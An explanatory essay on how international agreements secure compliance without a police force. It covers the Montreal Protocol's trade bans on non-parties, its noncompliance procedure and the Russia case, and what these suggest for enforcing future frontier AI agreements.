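# Compliance tools from trade, finance and environmental agreements as models for enforcing AI agreements

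## How international agreements without a police force secure compliance

International agreements are commitments between states on matters such as trade, weapons, finance and pollution, and those that create legal obligations are called treaties. States that join a treaty are its Parties, and all others are non-parties. A treaty binds only states that consent to it, and there is no world police force to arrest a government that violates one. The nearest substitute is the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize military action, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto its decisions.

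States have nevertheless found ways to make one another comply. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bars its Parties from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with non-parties. The World Trade Organization (WTO) can allow a country that has won a case to withdraw trade benefits from the loser. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered wildlife, a committee can recommend that members stop trading listed species with an offender. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of deficient countries, and banks act on them. Climate agreements have had much weaker tools.

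These arrangements are relevant to AI because governments and researchers are now discussing agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Any such agreement would have to settle what happens to a country that breaks the rules or never signs. The UN Security Council could not enforce the agreement where enforcement would matter most, against the United States and China, because these two leading AI powers each hold a veto.

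### Joining, complying and leaving

An agreement has to get countries to join, meet their obligations, and stay. A tool that solves one of these problems can make another worse.

Whether a country joins an agreement depends largely on how well it can do by staying out. *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (Greenspon, 2020) calls these alternatives the country's outside options. If a European country opts out of the European Union's single market, many of its neighbours will not accept its products. By contrast, a forest owner loses little by ignoring the Forest Stewardship Council, a certification scheme for timber, and about 90% of the world's forests are not certified by it. Staying out becomes less attractive as membership grows, because there are fewer outsiders left to deal with. The first members are harder to attract. To address this, the Maritime Labour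 Convention, which sets working conditions on ships, was designed to take effect only after 30 countries with a third of the world's shipping tonnage had ratified it.

Compliance can break down when a member cheats or when one leaves. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Iran, a Party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built up a secret nuclear programme until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Sanctions and negotiations led to a 2015 deal in which Iran agreed to limit its programme and admit inspectors, and other countries agreed to lift sanctions. After the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, Iran at first kept to the deal, as inspectors confirmed, but it complied less and less as the tightening American sanctions removed its reason to do so.

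A stiff penalty gives members a reason to comply, but it also makes staying outside more attractive, and a member that expects to be penalized may leave. Rewards for joining attract members but don't deter cheating unless the other members can take the rewards away. Many agreements avoid these problems by requiring little. The Maritime Labour Convention covers over 90% of the world's shipping fleet, Greenspon notes, and critics call its standards lax. The most useful tool would impose the same loss on a country whether it never joined, cheated or left, but few agreements have such a tool.

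### When compliance pays

Compliance means behaviour that matches what an agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. Enforcement is narrower: imposing a cost, or threatening one, so that violating or staying outside does not pay. For a government that weighs costs and benefits, the basic condition is

G < p × L

where G is the gain from violating, p is the chance of being caught, and L is the loss that follows. The loss has to be credible and has to arrive in time. If the other members carry out their threat only with probability c, and only after t years, a government that discounts the future at a rate r per year will compare G with p × c × L / (1 + r)^t.

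An example with invented numbers shows how much those qualifications matter. Suppose a country could gain $100 million by secretly exceeding a fishing quota, inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing, and the penalty would cost the country $300 million. The expected loss is $150 million, so the country complies. But if the other members have business interests there and impose the same $300 million penalty only half the time, the expected loss falls to $75 million and cheating pays. Inspectors would then need a two-in-three chance of catching the country just to make it indifferent between cheating and complying. Cheating also pays if the penalty is certain once the country is caught but takes five years of hearings, because at a discount rate of 10% a year the expected loss is worth about $93 million today.

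A state that cheats can lose out even without a formal sanction. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, observes that much research since the mid-1980s has modelled international institutions on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better by cooperating over many. In that model, institutions help mainly by providing information. Once states know who has complied, they can answer cheating with cheating, or refuse to deal with a country that has a bad reputation. Treaties differ greatly in how they gather this information. Inspectors visit nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, as Wasil and colleagues point out, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors revealed it.

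Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violator could gain by cheating, but need not match the harm done to anyone else. They illustrate this with a model in which two countries each start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a while. With the values they chose, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting two periods. Bigger cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the general lesson is that agreements need more enforcement as they demand more.

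### Public goods and excludable benefits

In the tariff example, a country can raise its tariffs against one cheat and leave everyone else's trade alone. Environmental treaties mostly lack this option because they protect public goods, such as clean air, which nobody can keep a particular country from enjoying. If ten countries around a sea agree to stop dumping waste and one continues, the other nine could retaliate by dumping too, but they would foul their own beaches and those of every neighbour that had kept its promise. Downs and colleagues quote the political scientist Ronald Mitchell on this problem of retaliation that cannot be targeted, which harms compliant countries and may barely hurt the offender.

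A treaty without a police force needs an excludable benefit, one that members can withhold from a chosen country. Trade, finance and technology are the obvious candidates. If the treaty's own subject offers nothing to withhold, members can use a benefit from another field, which scholars call issue linkage. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban is an example.

An agreement on frontier AI would involve both kinds of good. Safety from a catastrophic accident or a runaway system is a public good because, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes, the harms would not stop at borders. A country that retaliated in kind, answering a rival's reckless training run with its own, would therefore add to the danger for everyone, itself included. But compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, can be withheld. It depends on specialized chips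 from a small number of suppliers, and Scholefield and colleagues cite earlier research that calls it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable." A finished AI service is much harder to withhold. Greenspon points out that its country of origin is difficult to establish, so a firm under strict rules could quietly buy services from a firm under lax ones.

### Why states break treaties

All of this assumes that governments weigh costs and benefits, and that most violations are deliberate. Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, disagreed with this starting point in *On Compliance* (1993). They argued that states generally tend to keep their agreements. Officials have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, so bureaucracies follow the established rule unless something has changed. Governments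 also negotiate treaties, often at length, and shape them to their interests before signing.

On this view, states usually fall short because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to carry out the obligation, or social and economic changes are beyond their government's control. The right response is therefore to clarify the rule, provide money and expertise, and make everyone's conduct visible. Sanctions are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. They also tend to work best against weak countries, and only strong countries can impose them alone, which the Chayeses thought made sanctions less legitimate. Their limited effect on strong countries is a problem for AI, where those are the countries that most need restraining. A treaty needs only as much compliance as its members find acceptable.

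Downs and colleagues largely accepted that states comply with their treaties, but rejected the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They compared the argument to a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut none. She counts equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties required little.

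Comparisons of compliance between treaties need to control for what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that forbids only what no state planned to do will have perfect compliance and no effect. The Chayeses recognized that a treaty can fail even when states comply with it. Members of the whaling convention kept fully within the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

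Counting violations will not settle the dispute. The Chayeses themselves doubted that anyone could measure a general rate of compliance, and asked how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. It would favour the Chayeses if states kept demanding treaties for years without any credible penalty, or if violations clustered in poor or disorganized countries and disappeared once help arrived. It would favour Downs and colleagues if rich, competent governments broke clear rules that they had ample time to meet, or if compliance rose when members added a penalty and changed nothing else. The Soviet weapons programme supports Downs and colleagues, though a secret arms programme is a rather extreme example. Anyone can call a treaty shallow after states have kept it, so the test is fair only if somebody estimates its depth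 separately, for instance from conditions before it was signed. Downs and colleagues concede that such estimates are crude.

### What an AI agreement might require, and what exists

The dispute matters for AI because the possible obligations differ greatly in depth. The lightest would require states to tell one another about dangerous incidents, large training runs or test results. A country would gain fairly little by cheating on this duty, and the likely failures are the kind the Chayeses describe, such as disagreement over what counts as an incident. A heavier obligation would require each state to regulate its own AI firms to an agreed standard. That takes laws, inspectors and reliable tests. Scholefield and colleagues report that the testing of AI models is still an immature science, so honest failures would be common and hard to tell from evasion. The heaviest would limit training itself,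 for example by capping the compute a developer may use. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead would have much to gain by cheating, so the warning from Downs and colleagues applies fully.

As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between states limits the training or release of frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the largest models, but it is the law of a single bloc and does not cap training.

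The most prominent recent document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI), which is between a government and companies rather than between states. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*,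 a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, notes that the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, language that any government lawyer would strike from an enforceable contract. L in the condition above is therefore little more than the embarrassment a company would suffer.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is the one AI treaty with broad support. It aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its 21 signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records only one ratification, by the European Union. Eunews reports that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members,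 before it takes effect. Even then, states would have much freedom in how they apply it to private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main obligations to companies directly, whereas Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures."

The United Nations' work on AI has so far produced forums for discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to create a framework for managing AI risks by the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). Talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject with a much longer history, ended that month with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but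 no commitment to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

The two leading powers, the United States and China, have an early reporting arrangement. In September 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future," according to the Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. At their November meeting the two leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

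Even the incident channel depends on domestic rules that do not yet exist. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, observes that no US federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that the White House accord sets no deadline for doing so. China's government has more power over its companies but divides it among several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill to use it. The leading developers in both countries currently do not supply the information that the channel is supposed to carry.

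## Trade bans on countries outside the treaty: the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans, destroy ozone. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to cut these chemicals, and later amendments extended it to many others. The Protocol limits how much of each chemical a Party may produce and consume, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Developing countries have later deadlines but must reach the same end point. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, and by 2009 every country had ratified it, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*.

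*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for negotiators of a plastics treaty, identifies two problems for any treaty of this kind: how to get outside countries to join, and how to stop them from benefiting from other countries' cuts while making none. The Montreal Protocol addresses both with the trade ban in Article 4.

### What Article 4 bans

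The original *Article 4* of the Protocol (published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty) gave Parties one year after the treaty took effect to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties. It banned exports to non-parties only for developing-country Parties, starting in 1993. After later amendments, the current *Article 4*, also published by the Secretariat, requires every Party to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties as of 1 January 1990, and exports of these chemicals to non-parties as of 1 January 1993. Chemicals added later have their own import and export bans, and those on HCFCs, a less damaging substitute for CFCs, began in 2004.

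If the treaty had banned trade only in the chemicals themselves, a country outside it could still have exported refrigerators filled with CFCs. Article 4 therefore required the Parties to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and to ban imports of those products from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect. A Party that formally objects to the list does not have to impose the ban.

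The negotiators also hoped the trade bans would cover goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. The Parties gave themselves until January 1994 to decide whether this was feasible. After their technical panel studied the question, they concluded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* that a ban on such goods was "not feasible" at that stage, and they never adopted one. Customs officers can inspect a refrigerator for CFCs, but a circuit board cleaned with them may carry no trace. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty with goods designed using a forbidden model.

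Parties must also discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals. They may not offer new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports of plants and equipment that would help a non-party produce them. Technology for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals is exempt.

The only exception to the ban is that a meeting of the Parties may permit trade with a non-party if it finds that the country fully complies with the Protocol's limits and has submitted the data to prove it. A state that faces a legal or diplomatic obstacle to joining can therefore avoid the ban by meeting these conditions. The exception also makes the ban easier to defend as a protection for the ozone layer, since a country that makes the same cuts as members need not lose trade just because it hasn't joined.

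Two details of the drafting strengthen the ban considerably. First, each Party has to write the ban into its own customs law, as the European Community did, and it then applies to every non-party by default. A vote is needed only if a non-party wants an exemption. Second, non-parties include any state that has not agreed to control the substance in question, so a country that joined in 1990 but rejected a later amendment is a non-party for the chemicals in that amendment. Parties that accept the limits and then miss them fall under a separate and much gentler procedure.

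### The tipping point

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) calls the trade restriction the Protocol's main incentive for countries to participate and comply. He argues that if some countries restrict CFCs and trade remains free, production moves to countries that don't restrict them, and this leakage offsets part of the members' effort. A ban on trade with non-members stops the leakage, but both sides lose the gains from that trade. Which side loses more depends on how many countries have joined. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out the payoffs in a 2016 version of Barrett's model, and an example with invented numbers shows how it works.

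Suppose there are 21 identical countries. Cutting CFCs costs a country $100 million a year and gives each of the 21 a benefit of $40 million. If all of them cut, each receives $840 million in benefits for its $100 million. But a country gets only $40 million back from its own cut, so it saves $60 million by staying out, whatever the others do, and without a trade ban no country joins. If half of each cut leaks, reappearing as extra production elsewhere, a country gets back only $20 million and saves $80 million by staying out.

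Under a ban on trade between members and outsiders, a country that joins the treaty pays the $60 million and loses its trade with every outsider, while a country that stays out loses its trade with every member. In this example, trade between any two countries is worth $10 million a year to each of them.

| Other countries already in the treaty | Annual loss from joining ($ million) | Annual loss from staying out ($ million) |
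|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 + 200 = 260 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 + 150 = 210 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 + 100 = 160 | 100 |
| 13 | 60 + 70 = 130 | 130 |
| 15 | 60 + 50 = 110 | 150 |
| 20 | 60 + 0 = 60 | 200 |

With five members, the ban harms members more than outsiders, since each member gives up 16 trading partners and each outsider only five. A country becomes better off joining once more than 13 others have joined. Each new member then makes staying out less attractive, so the remaining countries join too. The outcome can settle with every country in or every country out, and the first country to join does badly unless others follow.

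For N countries, with z others already inside, joining pays when

z > (N − 1)/2 + c/(2g)

where c is the net cost of joining to the country itself ($60 million here) and g is the value of trade with one partner ($10 million). As long as joining has a net cost, more than half of the other countries have to be in before the ban starts to pull. It also has to cover trade that countries care about. If trade with each partner were worth only $2 million, the tipping point would be 25 other members in a world that has only 20, and the ban could not bring anybody in.

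Unlike the countries in the model, real countries differ in size, so an outsider that sells refrigerators loses far more business when a large market joins than when a small one does. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market left to outsiders shrank with each new member until a critical mass had joined, after which the rest had little choice but to join. The model also assumes that the ban hurts each outsider in proportion to the number of members, but a country that neither imported CFCs nor exported anything containing them had nothing to lose, however many others had joined.

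### Getting past the threshold

A minimum participation clause, like the one in the Maritime Labour Convention, can spare the first members those early losses by delaying the treaty's entry into force until enough countries have ratified it. If the 21 countries set the threshold at 15, countries that ratify early lose nothing while they wait, because neither the cuts nor the ban apply yet. Once they apply, each member loses $120 million but would lose $140 million outside the treaty, so it has reason to stay. With a threshold of eight, each member would lose $190 million inside the treaty and only $70 million outside, so the treaty would probably collapse. If all 21 had to ratify, any one country could block the treaty or demand something in return for ratifying.

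Article 16 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* required at least eleven ratifications before the treaty could take effect, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the chemicals in 1986. The consumption requirement ensured, as a minimum number of countries alone could not, that members would make up most of the world market from the start. The trade ban therefore threatened outsiders with the loss of far more trade than members would lose.

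A threat of this kind works only if countries believe it, and Barrett points out that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, because they also hurt the countries imposing them. Article 4 partly avoids this problem. A Party that bans CFCs from outside the treaty also protects its own manufacturers from competitors that face no limits, and protects the cuts it has already made. It would have reason to enforce the ban even if doing so persuaded no other country to join.

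If the threat works, members seldom have to carry it out, because few outsiders are left. In the example, a ban among 21 members interrupts no trade. Barrett goes further and writes that the Protocol's trade restrictions "have not been imposed". That overstates the legal position, since Parties had to have import bans in place from 1990, 19 years before membership became universal. It is more accurate to say that the prospect of exclusion changed governments' minds before exclusion had cost them much. Nobody seems to have added up how much trade the ban actually stopped.

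### Evidence that the ban brought countries in

Several accounts credit the ban with helping to attract signatories. Duncan Brack, in a 1996 book on the Protocol and trade, concluded that the trade provisions contributed significantly both to this and to limiting ozone depletion. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) calls the restrictions a significant incentive and notes that, by one count, only about 15 companies made the chemicals. Most countries therefore had to import what they used, and once the producing countries had joined, the ban covered almost every supplier. These accounts are historians' judgements, and none measures how many countries would have joined without Article 4.

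The dates of ratification do not show whether the trade bans led countries to join. The last country joined 20 years after the treaty began. The first four amendments, each of which exposed countries that had not accepted it to new trade bans, became universal in 2014. Universal membership alone is weak evidence that the bans worked, since nearly every country has also joined the UN climate convention, which has no trade ban. But Barrett notes that the convention does not require its members to reduce emissions. The Protocol required all of its members eventually to give up chemicals they were using, so it passes the test of depth that Downs and colleagues proposed, and its membership needs more explanation than the convention's.

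Governments have little reason to announce that they joined a treaty under threat. The most direct testimony comes from the consultancy Guidehouse Insights, which reports that US businesses supported ratification of the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the protocol partly because countries outside it would face trade restrictions. Those restrictions do not account for the American cuts in the chemicals it covers, because Congress had already passed a law requiring them in 2020.

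One useful statistical study measures something slightly different, namely whether countries in regional trade agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments sooner. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, combined a World Bank database of these agreements with the amendments' ratification dates. They found 44 agreements that require members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Protocol, beginning with the North American Free Trade Agreement and an African agreement in 1994. Countries in such agreements ratified amendments sooner. Countries in trade agreements without an ozone clause also ratified sooner, and the researchers suggest that their governments did not want to endanger the trade they had just gained.

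That is consistent with Barrett's argument that countries with more trade at stake are quicker to join. However, the study compares countries by their trade agreements, and Article 4 applied to all of those countries. Countries that sign trade agreements may also be quicker to ratify treaties in general. Lundberg and colleagues try to address such problems statistically, but they also note that there are few rigorous studies of the Protocol's effects. Nobody has isolated the trade ban's effect on membership.

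### Other reasons for the Protocol's success

Sceptics can explain much of the protocol's record without the trade ban. Replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and the benefits were large, mainly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable". *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* notes that the companies making CFCs were the ones best placed to develop and sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed. According to the Stimson Center's history, industry opposition weakened once companies saw that controls were inevitable and began to research alternatives.

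*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* summarizes earlier research which found that the benefits of acting exceeded the costs for most countries, and that influential states had reason to act even if others did nothing. The United States, which accounted for about a third of world CFC production and consumption, banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, according to the OECD. That was nine years before the Protocol, and no other country had threatened it. Aerosols were among the easier uses to give up, so the ban is weak evidence that the United States would have eliminated CFCs entirely on its own. It does suggest that the United States would have joined the Protocol without Article 4.

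These explanations are compatible with the one based on the ban, because cheap substitutes lower c in the formula above. If the net cost of joining falls from $60 million to $20 million, the tipping point falls from 13 other members to 11. A country whose own benefit far exceeds its own cost will also join even when hardly anyone else has, which moves membership closer to the tipping point for everyone else. These conditions made it easier for the ban to bring countries in. If CFCs had been as hard to replace as coal and oil, the same ban might have brought in nobody.

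Funding is the strongest alternative to the trade bans as an explanation for why developing countries joined. In June 1990 the Parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying, such as converting a factory to a new refrigerant. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the others, and its decisions need a majority of each group. Contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023. The Stimson Center reports that the Fund helped persuade China to accept the amended Protocol. India worried about depending on rich countries for the new technology, and the 1990 amendment committed those countries to transfer it as well as to pay.

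India's and China's decisions to join are the hardest to explain by the trade ban alone. Both had very large domestic markets and could expect to need much more refrigeration, so losing foreign trade in CFCs threatened them less than it threatened a small importer. They held out until rich countries offered money. Unlike a trade ban, payments need new funding every few years, but they also work on a country with little relevant trade to lose.

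The effects of the trade bans and the Fund are very difficult to separate because both were introduced at about the same time. The first import ban began in January 1990, and the Parties set up the Fund five months later. The amendment containing the financial commitments took effect in 1992, and the first export bans followed in 1993. A developing country that joined in those years faced both a growing penalty for staying out and a growing reward for joining, so it is impossible to tell from its ratification date which mattered more.

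The ban kept CFC production from moving to non-parties that would then have sold to members, because Parties had to prohibit those imports, whatever their reasons for joining. It probably also led small and middle-sized countries that bought CFCs or sold refrigerators and air conditioners to members to join sooner. The original core members joined for other reasons, and China and India seem to have needed payment. The Protocol offers no example of the ban forcing a large producer to join when it was determined to stay out and nobody had offered to pay it.

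### The Kigali Amendment

For a few years after 2014, the non-party rules applied to almost no countries. They became relevant again in October 2016, when the Parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Industry had adopted HFCs to replace the earlier chemicals. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but some warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

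The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) reproduces the amendment's text, which has two minimum participation clauses. The limits on HFCs needed 20 ratifications and took effect on 1 January 2019. The ban on trade with non-parties needed 70 and takes effect on 1 January 2033. From then on, parties to the amendment must ban HFC imports from and exports to countries that have not accepted it. These countries all belong to the Montreal Protocol, but they will count as non-parties for HFCs. They can still apply for the exemption for non-parties that comply anyway.

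The HFC ban is narrower than the one on CFCs. The amendment adds HFCs to the paragraphs on trade in the chemicals and on the export of production technology, but not to those on products. A country outside the amendment could still sell air conditioners containing HFCs to members, but it would have to make the gas itself or get it from other countries outside it.

Because the limits began 14 years before the ban, the amendment gives a rough idea of how countries behave while a trade penalty is still years away. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) lists the date of each ratification. There were 65 by the end of 2018, 64 more over the next three years, and another 40 between then and October 2025. Ratifications passed the second threshold in the spring of 2019. China and India joined in 2021, the United States in 2022 and Saudi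 Arabia in 2025. Ratification was fastest when the ban was furthest away, although some slowing is natural, since the keenest countries join any treaty first.

HFC use has also started to fall without the ban, which takes effect in 2033. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing for the tenth anniversary, reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries, both fell before any obligation to reduce them began. Throughout this period, the Multilateral Fund paid for projects in 141 developing countries to support ratification and prepare for the controls, and it has approved a first stage of HFC reduction plans in 91. This funding and the example of earlier phase-outs explain much of the progress. The coming ban may also have influenced governments and companies, particularly companies deciding what to build in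 factories that will run for decades.

By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 Parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The 22 still outside were:

- in Africa, Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan
- in Asia and the Middle East, Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Myanmar, the State of Palestine, Qatar, Timor-Leste, Uzbekistan and Yemen
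- in Europe, Monaco and Ukraine
- in the Caribbean and South America, Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Guyana, Jamaica and Suriname

None of these is among the world's largest economies, and with participation well past the tipping point, they have little to gain by holding out. Several are at war or recovering from one. The Tehran Times' *MOP38* reports that the head of Iran's ozone unit blames the delay in ratifying on American and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure. This official explanation is convenient, but it resembles the lack of capacity that the Chayeses thought lay behind many failures to comply. A trade ban gives governments a reason to ratify but doesn't help those struggling to pass laws or staff a customs service, and they may still not have ratified when the ban begins in 2033.

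## Assistance first and penalties later: the Montreal Protocol's noncompliance procedure

Article 4 applies to countries outside the Montreal Protocol. A Party that misses its own limits goes through the treaty's noncompliance procedure, which starts with help and keeps penalties in reserve. Victor (1996) recounts in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that the United States proposed an elaborate procedure late in the negotiations, some European participants took this for a tactic to clutter the agenda, and the delegates ran out of time. Article 8 therefore left the details for later, and the Parties adopted an interim version in 1990 and a permanent one in 1992. Norway and some others wanted a tougher system, but Parties that doubted they could meet the limits were reluctant to create one.

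### How a case proceeds

The current rules, in the UN Environment Programme's *Annex II* (1998), allow a case to begin in three ways. First, any Party can write to the Ozone Secretariat with evidence against another. The Secretariat forwards the complaint to the accused government within two weeks, the government normally has three months to reply, and the file must go to the Implementation Committee within six months. Second, the Secretariat can start a case itself if it notices a possible violation while preparing its reports and cannot settle the matter with the government concerned. Third, a Party can report itself if it finds that it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

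The Implementation Committee has ten member Parties, elected for two years and balanced by region. It usually meets twice a year to establish the facts of each case, look for the causes and seek an "amicable solution". It may gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. A Party involved in a case may argue its side but may not help draft the recommendation. The Committee meets in private. Most comparable treaty bodies admit observers, according to the *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

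The Committee only recommends. The Meeting of the Parties, the annual conference of all members, makes the decision, and UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* sets out its options:

- assistance, such as money, technology, training and help with collecting data
- cautions
- suspension of specific rights and privileges under the Protocol, including those concerning trade, technology and funding

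Suspension matters most for enforcement, because the Parties could use it to treat a violator as a non-party and stop trading the controlled chemicals with it. A country that cheated would face much the same loss as one that never joined. The list does not require the Parties to try the measures in order, though Russia later argued that it did.

In its first years the Committee dealt mainly with missing data. Victor found that it summoned 16 Parties that had persistently failed to report their production and trade. Four did not cooperate, and half of those it questioned brought some figures to the meeting or sent them shortly before. The one threat to cut off a country's money, made against Mauritania, worked almost at once. Mauritania had sent its data by the time the Parties met in December 1995, and they withdrew the draft decision on its status, according to UNEP's *Report of the 7th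 Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995). But reporting data takes little effort, and Victor concluded that the Committee's direct influence was evident only where Parties could comply fairly easily. For developing countries, he thought funding had mattered more.

### Russia admits it will miss the deadline

The first hard case involved Russia, which in 1992 made about 10% of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals, used about 7%, and supplied most of the former Soviet republics. As an industrialized country, it had to stop making and using CFCs by January 1996 and pay into the Multilateral Fund rather than draw on it. By April 1996 it owed the Fund more than $54 million.

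Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, follows the case through its first two years. Russia warned the other Parties in October 1994 that it might not comply. In May 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in a statement asking for relief. The Committee treated the statement as a self-report, although none of the five had formally submitted one, and opened a case. Russia wanted up to five more years, financial help and no new restrictions on its exports. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol, and that the Soviet collapse was an event beyond its control. The first argument was weak, since Russia itself had ratified the 1990 amendment.

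Russia and the Committee could not agree on monitoring or trade, so the Committee sent its recommendations to the Parties without Russia's consent. In December 1995 the Parties adopted them, largely intact, over Russia's objection. When Russia demanded a vote, the Secretariat replied that if only one Party objected, the practice was to record the objection and treat the decision as adopted by consensus. Without that practice, any violator could have blocked a decision against itself.

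In UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, the Parties allowed Russia to export controlled chemicals to industrialized Parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, provided that it prevented re-export to other Parties. They recommended international aid, but asked that payments depend on Russia settling any questions about its reports and actions with the Committee. They did not give Russia a formal extension.

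The Parties' export limits permitted some exports without expressly prohibiting the rest, and Werksman doubted whether they amounted to a ban. Some developing countries, which competed with Russia for the remaining legal market, had pushed for stricter limits. Russia protested that the Parties had chosen the harshest measure without trying milder ones first, but it then restricted its exports. According to UNEP's *Decision IX/31*, from July 1996 it exported only to developing countries and CIS members. The legal trade it gave up was probably small, because other industrialized countries also had to stop using CFCs by January 1996.

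The money came mainly from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, in three instalments. The GEF asked for the Committee's opinion before approving the second, then made it conditional on Russia giving satisfactory answers to the Committee's questions. In late 1996 the Parties formally found Russia in noncompliance and, in UNEP's *Decision VIII/25*, kept the link between payments and progress. Russian consumption of CFCs fell by 41% that year, to 12,345 tonnes. (The tonnages for Russia are weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys.)

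By 1998 Russia had promised to end the production and use of CFCs and halons by 1 June 2000. Under UNEP's *Decision X/26*, the Parties would treat Russia like a Party in good standing, and it would keep receiving aid, as long as it met its commitments. The Parties also formally cautioned that if Russia missed its dates, they would consider suspension, which could include trade measures under Article 4 to cut off the supply of CFCs and halons.

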